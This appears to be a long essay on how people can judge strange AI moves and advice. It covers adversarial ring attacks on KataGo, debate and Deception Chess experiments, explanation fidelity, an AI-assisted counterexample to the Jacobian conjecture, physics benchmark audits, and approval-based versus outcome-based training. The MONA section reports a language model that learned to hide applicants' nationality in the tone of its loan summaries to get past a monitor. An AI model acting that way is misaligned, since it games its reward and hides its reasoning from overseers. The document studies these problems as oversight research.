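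But the attacker also learned to set deeper traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 for the early attacker's wins against a much shorter search. When the team took five positions from games KataGo had lost at one million visits and let it search them with a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five.

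### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began having KataGo start about 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By the following May, the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used even a modest search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program. The retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits, using a slightly different version of the same trap.

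Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was Wu's, after more training. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program around a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so it combined information mainly from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the error.

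The team trained new attackers against each defence and tested them with the defender using 65,536 visits per move:

| Defence | Attacker's training cost as a share of the defender's | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 13% | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 42% |
| Transformer | 467% | 78% |

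The two versions of KataGo in the second row faced different attackers, so the row does not show that extra training made KataGo more vulnerable. The training compute for the transformer's attacker looks large relative to the transformer's partly because the transformer had little training. Most of the attacker's compute went into its earlier training against KataGo.

All four attackers used rings, but they varied the ring's size, its location and the shape of the group inside. That was enough to defeat a program that had learned to handle earlier versions. These variations make almost no difference to a person. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur could defend against the attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the inside group. Some beginners might save the ring without noticing the danger, because they waste moves capturing stones that are already lost.

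Another attacker found a mistake unrelated to rings. The attacker led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to recapture, but doing so would have repeated an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid, so one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but far fewer when KataGo searched more.

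The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the new attacks against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. He then tried the attack with the largest rings and won on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The transformer was easier, and he beat it at 65,536 visits.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers reduced the attack's estimated chance of success to 24%, from 70% against a purely convolutional network. The estimates come from 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied. After its first repair, KataGo also resisted the old attacker, so a new attacker trained against the mixed network is the harder test.

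According to its training website, KataGo now uses transformers too. Its first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and its strongest network is now a transformer. The developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient, but their announcements don't mention rings. The site's ratings don't show whether the new networks handle rings better, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which tries to create rings. KataGo's transformers may do better than the one Tseng and colleagues built, which had much less training and no special ring positions to learn from. But their result is a good reason not to assume that the new design has fixed the problem.

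### How often an expert's objection is right

KataGo's victories are good evidence that its typical move is sound, but much weaker evidence that a strange move in an unusual position is. AlphaGo's errors in 2016 could have seemed like isolated accidents, but Wang and colleagues' attacker could make KataGo repeat its mistake in game after game. An amateur who thought KataGo's move in those games looked like a mistake would have been right.

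A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice of positions matters. Suppose a program makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 moves during ordinary play. An expert reviews its moves and objects to 90% of the mistakes and 2% of the good moves. Now suppose an opponent steers the program into positions where it makes a mistake once in 10 moves. For 10,000 moves of each kind, the expected results are:

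| | Ordinary play | Positions chosen by an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the program makes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes the expert objects to | 9 | 900 |
| Good moves the expert objects to | 200 | 180 |
| Real mistakes per 100 objections | 4 | 83 |

In ordinary play, 96 of every 100 moves that the expert calls errors are good, so it makes sense to side with the program. When the opponent chooses the positions, 83 of every 100 moves that the expert calls errors are real mistakes, even though the expert is no better at spotting mistakes.

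The expert may also find good moves harder to recognise in unusual positions. If the expert objected to 10% of the good moves there instead of 2%, only half of the objections would be right. Half would still be far too many for an evaluator to dismiss the objections because of the program's record.

When an objection comes with a concrete sequence of moves, the evaluator can do more than compare averages. In the ring positions, a critic can point out which liberties White will fill and show that Black cannot stop it. The evaluator could then settle the matter by playing out those moves on a board.

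Asking another engine might not reveal KataGo's mistake. Kasparov and Kramnik reasonably changed their minds about Deep Blue after other programs chose the same moves. But Wu had found that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, another strong program, also had great trouble with rings of stones, so they might make the same mistake as KataGo.

### When the rarity of rings matters

Large rings almost never arise in ordinary play, which explains why KataGo's weakness stayed hidden. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the problem before they did. Someone who reviews ordinary games with KataGo can mostly ignore the weakness unless a large ring appears.

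The reply holds when nobody is steering the game towards the program's weaknesses and the user can tolerate an occasional serious mistake. It fails against an opponent who can practise on a copy of the program or on a similar one. The attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs in normal play.

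An evaluator can also end up with unusual positions when nobody is trying to make the program fail. For example, a researcher who collects a program's strangest-looking moves does not have a random sample of its play, so those moves may be wrong much more often than the program's average error rate suggests.

Some weaknesses also appear in ordinary openings. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the flying dagger, the complicated corner sequence that Shin Jin-seo chose in the 2026 handicap match. Wu corrected this by adding positions from the sequence to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was trained without those positions, and it lost to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying the flying dagger. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a second game, which the transformer won.

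## Experiments with advisers who argue for chess moves

The programs in the earlier cases could be wrong, but none was designed to persuade anyone to play a bad move. An adviser who wants the evaluator to lose can recommend a blunder and invent reasons for it, so the evaluator has to judge the reasons as well as the move.

### One line as evidence about a whole tree

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose having two AI advisers argue against each other in front of a human judge. They explain the idea with Go. A novice cannot tell whether a program's move is the best one, but a second copy of the program can give its best reply and the first can answer. The two can continue until the game is over, when the novice only has to count the score.

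The best move depends on every possible continuation, and the novice sees just one. That one line is still evidence about the others, because each side chose the moves that were best for it. In a simplified chess position, suppose White can retreat the queen or capture with a rook. Black then has two replies, and White has two moves after each. The numbers are the true values of the final positions for White, in pawns:

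| White's move | Black's reply | Final positions White can choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Queen retreat | Knight move | +1 or −2 |
| Queen retreat | Pawn move | +2 or 0 |
| Rook capture | Knight move | +5 or +3 |
| Rook capture | Pawn move | −1 or −4 |

White will pick the higher number in a row, and Black will pick the reply whose row is worse for White:

value of the retreat = min(max(+1, −2), max(+2, 0)) = +1

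value of the capture = min(max(+5, +3), max(−1, −4)) = −1

An evaluator who can't work this out can ask two advisers, one recommending the retreat and the other the capture. To test the capture, its supporter plays White and the other adviser plays Black. Black replies with the pawn move, and White can do no better than −1. The advisers then swap colours to test the retreat. Black replies with the knight move, and White reaches +1. The evaluator correctly chooses the retreat after looking at two of the eight final positions. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, as in a typical chess position, there would be about 43,000 final positions, and the evaluator would still need to look at only two.

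The evaluator never sees what happens if Black answers the retreat with the pawn move. It can reasonably assume that this reply would not have helped Black, because an adviser who wanted to refute the retreat chose a different one. The assumption fails if that adviser missed the better reply. For example, if Black had overlooked the pawn move against the capture, the capture would have seemed worth +5.

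Irving and colleagues want the two advisers to be about equally strong, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that the other can't refute. Their theoretical argument also assumes that the honest adviser can carry out an exponentially long calculation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed forms of debate in which the honest adviser needs far fewer steps, even if the dishonest adviser can take exponentially many.

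### When the evaluator misjudges the final position

Now suppose the evaluator judges positions only by counting pieces. In the position worth +1, White has a strong attack but is three pawns behind, so the evaluator scores it −3. White's alternative in that row still scores −2. The retreat now seems worth −2 and the capture −1, so the evaluator chooses the capture. Neither adviser has made a mistake. Their debate found the best move according to the evaluator's scoring, but the scoring was wrong.

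A longer line would help if the attack eventually won material, but that might take dozens of moves. When a question would take too long to settle, Irving and colleagues want advisers to be able to admit ignorance and defend the admission. For example, an adviser could claim that a game will not be decided within 100 moves and prove it by holding out that long. This protects the evaluator from a false verdict, but it doesn't help persuade the evaluator to accept a good move like AlphaZero's Qc1.

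A liar also has an incentive to look for positions that the evaluator misjudges. Irving and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment with handwritten digits, where the judge was a program that had to identify a digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it didn't.

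The lies that still worked were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, while the judge's errors on random pixels were more spread out. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

### Deception Chess

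*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes an attempt on LessWrong to test human evaluators against human liars. A weak player faced a chess program and discussed each move in a group chat with three stronger players. One of these advisers wanted the player to win, and the other two wanted the player to lose.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, about 800–900 (US Chess Federation) | Max, new to chess |
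| Advisers | About 1500–1600 (US Chess Federation) | About 1900 (Chess.com) |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, perhaps 1200–1300 (US Chess Federation) | Komodo 10, officially 1400 (Chess.com) |
| Time limit | 3 hours, about 2.5 used | 3 hours, just over 2 used |
| Result | Win | Loss |
| Identified the liars? | No | Yes |

The two rating systems are not interchangeable, and Chess.com rates its programs generously. Nobody recorded how often the players followed the honest adviser. The written accounts mention 12 of that adviser's recommendations, and the players immediately followed five of them (three of seven in the first game and two of five in the second). These were mostly disputed moves, so the share for all moves was probably higher.

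In the first game, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended moving the queen to d5 on move 21. One of the liars, aphyer, privately agreed that this was the best move, but told Alex that Black could trap the queen there and that Zane was probably plotting against White. Alex moved the queen to d3 instead. An engine later showed that Black could have trapped the queen on d5, so the liar's invented objection saved Alex from a possibly decisive blunder.

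aphyer had planned to give good advice, build trust and betray Alex later, but the program collapsed before there was a chance. At the end, Alex thought there was a 70% chance that aphyer was the honest one. The other liar, Adam, pushed bad moves more openly. He suggested White's first big mistake and repeatedly recommended a king move that everyone else thought was bad. Adam also suspected that an early bishop move had given him away, although the engine rated it about as highly as the move Alex played.

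Alex mostly tried to judge the moves instead of working out who was lying. When all three advisers agreed on a move, Alex took that as strong evidence for it, and otherwise avoided positions that looked risky. Alex found this much easier than coming up with good moves unaided, and noticed playing better than usual. But such caution can also lead a player to reject good moves that look wrong. On move 30, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler endgame. Everyone was suspicious, and Alex played something else and won anyway. Zane wondered afterwards whether to have avoided suggesting such moves. An honest adviser who avoided them would be easier to trust, but would withhold the insights that an evaluator most needs help to accept.

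In the second game, White attacked Max's queen, and one of the liars suggested taking a rook instead of saving the queen. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder. Max was short of time and took the rook. White then took the queen and later checkmated Max. Afterwards, Max was sure that the adviser who suggested taking the rook had been lying. After learning that there were two liars, Max named the other with 90% confidence.

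Max also got confused about chess notation and could not follow lines longer than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, which the liars could do just as convincingly. Under these conditions, the line-of-play argument gives the honest adviser little advantage.

Zane never organised a third game. Two games are far too few to estimate how often honest advice wins, especially as the first result depended partly on a weak opponent and the second on the clock. They do show that finding good moves and identifying liars are different skills, since Alex only managed to find good moves and Max only managed to identify liars.

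### Arguments over single positions

An evaluator has many chances to learn from earlier advice over a whole game. In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) removed most of these chances by asking LessWrong readers to choose between two moves in a single position, and wrote the arguments for both sides.

In the first position, Black could move the queen to c5 or exchange queens on b5. Moving to c5 was stronger, though Black stood better after either. Of the five readers who stated a preference, three chose the exchange, including the strongest, who was rated 2100. One of the two who preferred c5 did so mainly because it looked less natural than the exchange. This reader guessed that Willis had found it with an engine, so it was probably right.

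Several readers complained that they could not check the longest lines. A player rated about 1450 had favoured c5 but switched to the exchange because the long line supporting c5 was hard to follow and seemed deceptive, although the adviser who gave it was honest.

In the second position, readers could question both advisers. The honest one recommended a move that an engine scored at +2 for White, and the liar recommended one that scored −2. The same player asked both several questions, then chose the liar's move with 75% confidence. The liar had shown a line in which White won material. Even after seeing the engine's scores, the player could not understand why Black was winning at the end of that line. Much as in the three-move example, the player trusted the material count in a position where it was misleading.

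Willis's advisers answered only the questions they were asked and did not respond to each other. Willis thought that asking the honest adviser about the liar's line would have exposed the disagreement. In a proper debate, the honest adviser would have objected without being asked, but the player would still have had to decide whom to believe.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a larger test, in which AI models took every role and argued about code and logic problems. A critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. One round of criticism produced most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

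### Whether reasons add anything to the move

Other researchers gave players only good advice and tested whether including reasons made it more useful. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, taught simple chess endgames to 60 online workers over three days. Each day they played three games without help, three with their group's form of help, and three more without help. Every position could be won in fewer than five moves against Stockfish's best defence.

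One group received no help, and a second saw the engine's best move highlighted. A third also got a reason that a program had taken from Stockfish's scoring formula, such as the danger to a king or a pawn's chance of promotion. The fourth group got these reasons plus notes about immediate captures, checks and upcoming checkmates, which the formula did not include.

The fourth group won significantly more of its unaided games than the groups with no help or with highlighted moves alone. It also chose better moves than the group with no help, but not significantly better ones than the group with highlighted moves. The group given reasons from the formula alone did not do significantly better than either of those groups. The two groups that received reasons did not differ significantly from each other, so the fourth group's better results cannot be confidently attributed to the notes about checkmate,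 which a beginner can easily check.

Participants judged their own progress poorly. On the first day, the groups performed about equally, yet the fourth group already felt it had improved more than the groups that were given no reasons. The third group also felt more improvement than the unaided group on the first two days, although its results were never significantly better.

Shymanski and colleagues, who taught forks and pins, found that empty explanations also raised scores during practice, while the program was recommending moves. People who received them scored significantly higher than people who saw only the moves, but their average fell by 21% when the help stopped. Perhaps the empty phrases made people more willing to follow the advice, which helped only because the advice was good.

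Naming an idea may not be enough to help a player either. Cui and colleagues gave the language model o3 the standard themes of each puzzle, such as "fork", but its score did not improve (0.61, compared with 0.62 without help). A description of the engine's planned moves and replies raised it to 0.81. A weaker model benefited from the themes but gained much more from the description. A player apparently needs to know what to do after each reply. Grandmasters could also see this in AlphaZero's lines when Schut and colleagues taught them without words.

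### Whether the explanations are the real reasons

An explanation can help a player without being the reason the engine chose the move. Das and Chernova took their reasons from Stockfish's own formula, so those reasons were at least part of its calculation, though they left out the search. Language models write more fluent explanations, but it is harder to know where these come from.

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tried to close this gap by connecting a small language model to the internal activations of a Leela Chess Zero network. Their system, QUEEN, writes an explanation, then gives its move and the line it predicts. To improve QUEEN, they had it analyse the positions after its most promising moves, combine the results into an explanation of the original position, and learn to write that explanation directly. After seven rounds,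 its estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's rating in fast games on Lichess.

QUEEN's explanations therefore draw on the consequences of the moves, and its recommendations are usually good. But Bhaskar and colleagues used language models to judge how coherent the explanations were, and measured accuracy by playing strength. Neither measure shows that the stated reasons determined the move, or that people would play better after reading the explanations.

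Press and Golubev also leave fidelity aside and ask only whether an explanation holds in similar positions. The failures they found are easy to recognise afterwards. In one case, Anthropic's Opus 5 explained an advantage with a pattern that required only a queen and at least one rook on each side. The pattern fitted all the examples the model had been given, but it also fitted every similar position in which the advantage had disappeared.

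Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested explanations that language models gave for their own moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova removed direct mentions of the move, then asked models to guess it from the position and the remaining text. GPT-4.1-mini, which had also written the explanations, recovered its own move 38–40% of the time. Two other models did so 6–10% of the time, and in a smaller test they did little better with the text than with the position alone. Even if the explanations contained the real reasons for the moves, other models could not make much use of them.

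### Whether arguments favour the good moves

An argument helps an evaluator choose between good and bad advice only if it makes good moves more acceptable by a larger amount than bad ones:

benefit = rise in acceptance of good moves − rise in acceptance of bad moves

Suppose arguments raise acceptance of both good and bad recommendations by 20 percentage points. If 95 of an adviser's 100 recommendations are good, the player accepts 19 more good moves and one more bad one, so the arguments look very helpful. If only 50 are good, the player accepts ten more of each. The teaching experiments could not detect this difference, because they included no deliberately bad recommendations. Deception Chess and Willis's debates included bad advice, but nobody received the same recommendations without the arguments.

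Parfenova's study comes closest, though the advice went to a language model, Qwen2.5-32B. The adviser, GPT-4.1-mini, recommended the puzzle's solution only about 8% of the time. In a test on 50 puzzles, Qwen ranked the recommended move first in about 9% of cases when it saw only the position, and in 50% when it also read the full explanation. It ranked the correct move first in 17% of cases without the explanation and 15% with it. When Parfenova removed the move and related clues from the explanation, Qwen ranked the recommended move first in only 12% of cases. Most of the persuasion therefore came from the recommendation itself, and the reasons did not steer Qwen towards the correct move.

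People may be more careful. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) found that even novices at the board game Diplomacy did not blindly follow an AI's advice. But it also cites studies from other fields in which people relied too much on incorrect explanations. In chess, nobody has yet shown that arguments raise people's acceptance of good moves more than their acceptance of bad ones.

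A direct test would be to recommend good moves to some players and bad moves to others in the same positions, with and without arguments. One reader of Zane's post suggested that language models could now play every role in Deception Chess, which would make thousands of games feasible. But a model may not be a good substitute for a human evaluator. When Cui and colleagues let opponents leave the main line, o3 gained more from machine-written descriptions than from a chess manual, while the students did not.

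## What changes when there is no game to win

The people who judged strange moves in chess and Go had four advantages. Everyone agreed that the goal was to win, and every game ended in a result. A critic could answer a doubtful move on the board and see what the reply achieved. Engines could also play on from the same position thousands of times at little cost. Other fields offer only some of this help:

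| | Chess and Go | Mathematical proof | Physics calculation | Long-term policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Yes | Yes, for a stated problem | Yes, for a defined quantity | Often disputed |
| Final result | At the end of the game | When every step checks | When independent calculations agree | After decades, mixed with other causes |
| Answer to an objection | Play the reply | Check the step | Redo the calculation | Make another forecast |
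| Cheap repetition | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |

### A mathematical surprise that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1939, is about polynomial maps. Such a map turns a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. If its Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from the map's derivatives, is not zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point, meaning that no two points very near it land in the same place. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so no two points land in the same place however far apart they are.

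On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that this was false in three dimensions. Monash Lens took its headline from the post: "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx". Alpöge had found a counterexample using the company's model Claude Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With variables x, y and z, and with u standing for 1 + xy, the map's three outputs are:

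u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer algebra program can confirm in moments. Yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). For the middle one, xy is −3/2 and u is −1/2, so the outputs are:

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

That is enough to refute the conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July. Other people published checks in Lean, another proof checker, the same day, so people could accept the result without finding the map plausible or trusting Fable's record.

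The map looked implausible. For three polynomials of degree seven, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant. All of them must cancel, but the polynomials have only 360 coefficients between them. (Tao's post gives 1,299, which is a slip, and 120, which is the number of coefficients in one polynomial.) Tao writes that the construction looks like "a massive miracle" in this form. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at the example.

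### What the explanation added

Tao's explanation builds on work other mathematicians did in the days after the announcement. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Three different pairs give the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of its three factors can be the linear polynomial, so multiplication is not reversible overall.

However, it can be reversed if we already know roughly where the linear polynomial's root is. For example, if we know that this root is close to 1, we can tell which pair produced the cubic, as long as the quadratic has no root near 1. Tao imposes one equation on the pairs that keeps the linear polynomial's root apart from the quadratic's roots and also fixes the scale of the two polynomials.

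A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, and Tao's equation leaves four dimensions. Requiring the cubic's t² coefficient to equal 1 leaves three. Tao proves by calculation that polynomial formulas can then relabel these pairs as the points of ordinary three-dimensional space, which most similar requirements on the cubic would not allow. The result is Alpöge's map after trivial changes of variable. But Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why this relabeling works. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) supplied a more general criterion the following month.

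All of this helped people find other counterexamples, though it did not make the original any more certain. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) used a geometric explanation by David Speyer to construct counterexamples in every dimension above two. In each dimension, the number of points that typically land in the same place can be as large as one likes. Speyer's explanation meets the demanding test of understanding because Gao could use it to solve new problems. Van den Essen also showed how someone could have reached a counterexample with elementary mathematics and no AI.

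AI also helped explain the map. One of the first geometric accounts, which Andy Jiang posted a day after the announcement, came from work with AI, and Fable 5 helped Gao with the proofs. Within days, mathematicians had a good idea of why the map worked, whereas experts still cannot explain the longest tablebase wins.

Counterexamples are unusually easy to check, whereas a long proof may take specialists months to read. A proof checker can do most of that work, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. Once someone has chosen the question, mathematics provides most of what a game does, including a way to check the answer.

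### Correct answers that experts marked wrong

Physicists usually have no proof checker, but they can repeat a calculation. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. To make marking simple, they asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right.

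Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked it wrong on what they call "several additional problems". They then looked more closely and consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case.

The specialists accepted Astra's answers after finding mistakes in their own calculations. The paper does not describe Astra arguing for its answers. Finding these mistakes is stronger evidence that Astra was right than finding its account persuasive would have been. The specialists may have known which number they were hoping to reach, but other physicists can check the errors they found.

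This kind of review can only raise a score, because it re-examines only the answers that disagree with the key. If the key and the model made the same mistake, nobody would notice. Shared mistakes should be rare when two people work separately, but some of the specialists used AI tools to solve their problems, so their answers may not have been fully independent of the models.

Always deferring to Astra would also have been a mistake. Without web access, it failed on three more problems, two of which it had rejected as unsolvable.

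*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit, in which physicists reviewed answers that six widely used tests had marked wrong. Each reviewer worked on problems from their own subfield and checked the question and official solution before the model's answer. On the three tests drawn from public sources, the reviewers examined 152 cases and attributed four to errors by the model. The other 148 came from faulty questions, solutions or marking.

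Many of those 148 came from marking software rather than from failures of expert judgement. On two of the three tests, the software caused most of the errors because it could not recognise a correct answer in a different form. One problem asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, with a fourth resting on top. The model answered P/(3√6), and the software gave no credit because the key had the equal expression √6P/18. On the third test, which more closely resembles Astra's case, 18 of the 22 cases came from defects in the question or the official solution, and only one was the model's error.

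The figure here, about 3 in 100, is close to the earlier calculation for ordinary play, in which only 4 of every 100 objections to a strong program were right. Ansari and colleagues had selected questions on which every attempt by one strong model had been marked wrong, which will pick up many broken questions. The result is a good reason to recheck the answer key when a strong model keeps disagreeing with it, but it doesn't show how often physicists are wrong in general.

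Choosing which problem to work on is harder to check. Chandra and colleagues say that agents asked for new problems dwelt on details a human might find uninteresting, though they present this as an impression rather than a measurement. The agents may have poor taste, or they may sometimes see promise that physicists overlook. It is hard to tell which, because there is no known correct answer to check against and it may take years to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile.

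### When a decision has neither a proof nor a clear result

Suppose an AI adviser tells a coastal city to abandon a district to the sea instead of building a wall. Like a quiet queen retreat mid-attack, this looks like giving up something valuable for no reason. But unlike chess players, the residents disagree about the goal. Some care most about their homes, others about the cost or their grandchildren's safety. And if a critic asks about a slower rise in sea level, the adviser can offer only another forecast.

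The outcome won't show whether the advice was good, either. A bad storm in the first decade would make it look brilliant, and fifty calm years would make it look foolish, whatever the odds were at the time. Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time and the alternative 50%. Even someone who already knew the 50% figure exactly would need about 100 independent trials of the first policy before the difference reached two standard errors, and the city gets only one trial.

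### How training on approval could remove move 37

Developers face the same difficulty when they train an adviser. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model then learns to produce outputs that this network scores highly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy imagines training AlphaGo this way in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024). People would say which of two Go positions they preferred. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a network could predict their preferences, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that look good to people instead of learning to win.

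As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an ordinary move wins 50% of the time and 90% of the raters approve of it, while a strange one wins 60% of the time and 10% approve:

| | Ordinary move | Strange move |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for winning | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average reward for approval | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Training on wins favours strange moves like AlphaGo's move 37, which training on approval nearly eliminates. AlphaGo's search could choose the move despite the policy network's low prior for it because the value network had learned from the results of games. If the value network had learned from approval instead, it would probably have rated the move poorly too, and more search would not have helped.

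David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that when experts judge an action before seeing its consequences, the system cannot discover better strategies that the experts underrate. They expect this to limit how well the system can perform.

That ceiling can still be well above what the raters could do. As Karpathy points out, people who can't write a good poem can often pick the best of several. An approval-trained system can therefore find ideas that nobody would have thought of, provided people recognise them when they see them. Unlike move 37, AlphaGo's move 40 in game 5 was probably such an idea, since players agreed it was right as soon as it appeared.

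Silver and Sutton want to reward systems for measured consequences instead. A tutoring system could learn from exam results, for example, and a system for reducing global warming could learn from carbon dioxide levels. People would still report whether they were satisfied, and their feedback would adjust which measurements counted. The approach suits tasks with quick results, but in the case of the coastal city, the reward would arrive decades later and be very noisy.

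Rewarding outcomes also rewards mistakes that happen to precede a success. AlphaGo, for example, won game 5 despite misplaying a fight. Over millions of training games, such mistakes average out because bad moves lead to losses more often than wins, but this can't happen with a policy that can be tried only once.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer can see the point of

Measured outcomes carry a further risk, because a system may learn to influence the measurement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that guards against this by deliberately giving up some strange strategies. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose each step by

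reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

Under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it uses

reward for this step + overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what happens next. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps whose future value the overseer can recognize. It gains nothing from a step that sets up a later trick unless the overseer approves of that step.

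In one experiment, a language model rewrote invented loan applications without the applicants' nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably even though the teacher's expenses nearly equalled their income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the applicant had very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

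Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because people did not see its value in advance. A system trained this way will not learn harmful strategies that its overseer can't understand, but it will also miss excellent ones. The researchers accept this because an incomprehensible strategy may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people can't always tell which. AlphaGo's designers did not face this problem, since the rules of Go define winning exactly.

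MONA is meant for systems much more capable than those of early 2025. The team does not recommend it for the early 2025 systems, whose tricks developers could still usually detect and correct. With MONA, more capable systems could still outperform people, since an overseer can often recognise a useful step without being able to find it or complete the plan.

### Approving after the outcome or after an argument

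An overseer could recover some good but strange strategies by waiting to see how they turn out. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this on the loan task by letting a fixed copy of the model finish each application and using its decision to score the summary. The hidden code returned, because summaries that revealed nationality led to better decisions. Waiting for the outcome would have let a model learn move 37, but it also lets models learn tricks like this code.

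The overseer could instead ask for better predictions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest consulting a prediction market or commissioning a research team, since traders or researchers might see the point of a step that one person would miss. For the coastal city, engineers and economists could spend a year studying the plan before anyone approved it. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden code and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer why, and the overseer would then approve the trick.

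The system could also explain each step before the overseer judges it. MONA permits this, and an overseer might have approved move 37 if AlphaGo could have shown convincing replies to the obvious objections. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations also give the system more opportunity to win approval for a bad step.

AI systems no longer lack persuasive ability. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed people's political views more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. The number of factual claims in a conversation, accurate or not, predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

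An overseer can limit this problem by checking the parts of an argument that can be checked. Engineers can test the adviser's estimate of the sea wall's cost, and within years they can begin to compare its sea-level forecasts with tide gauge readings. If the adviser does well on these questions, the city may reasonably extend some trust to the rest of its advice. But a good record on costs and tides is weak evidence that the adviser is right about how much a neighbourhood's survival should count against the safety of people not yet born.
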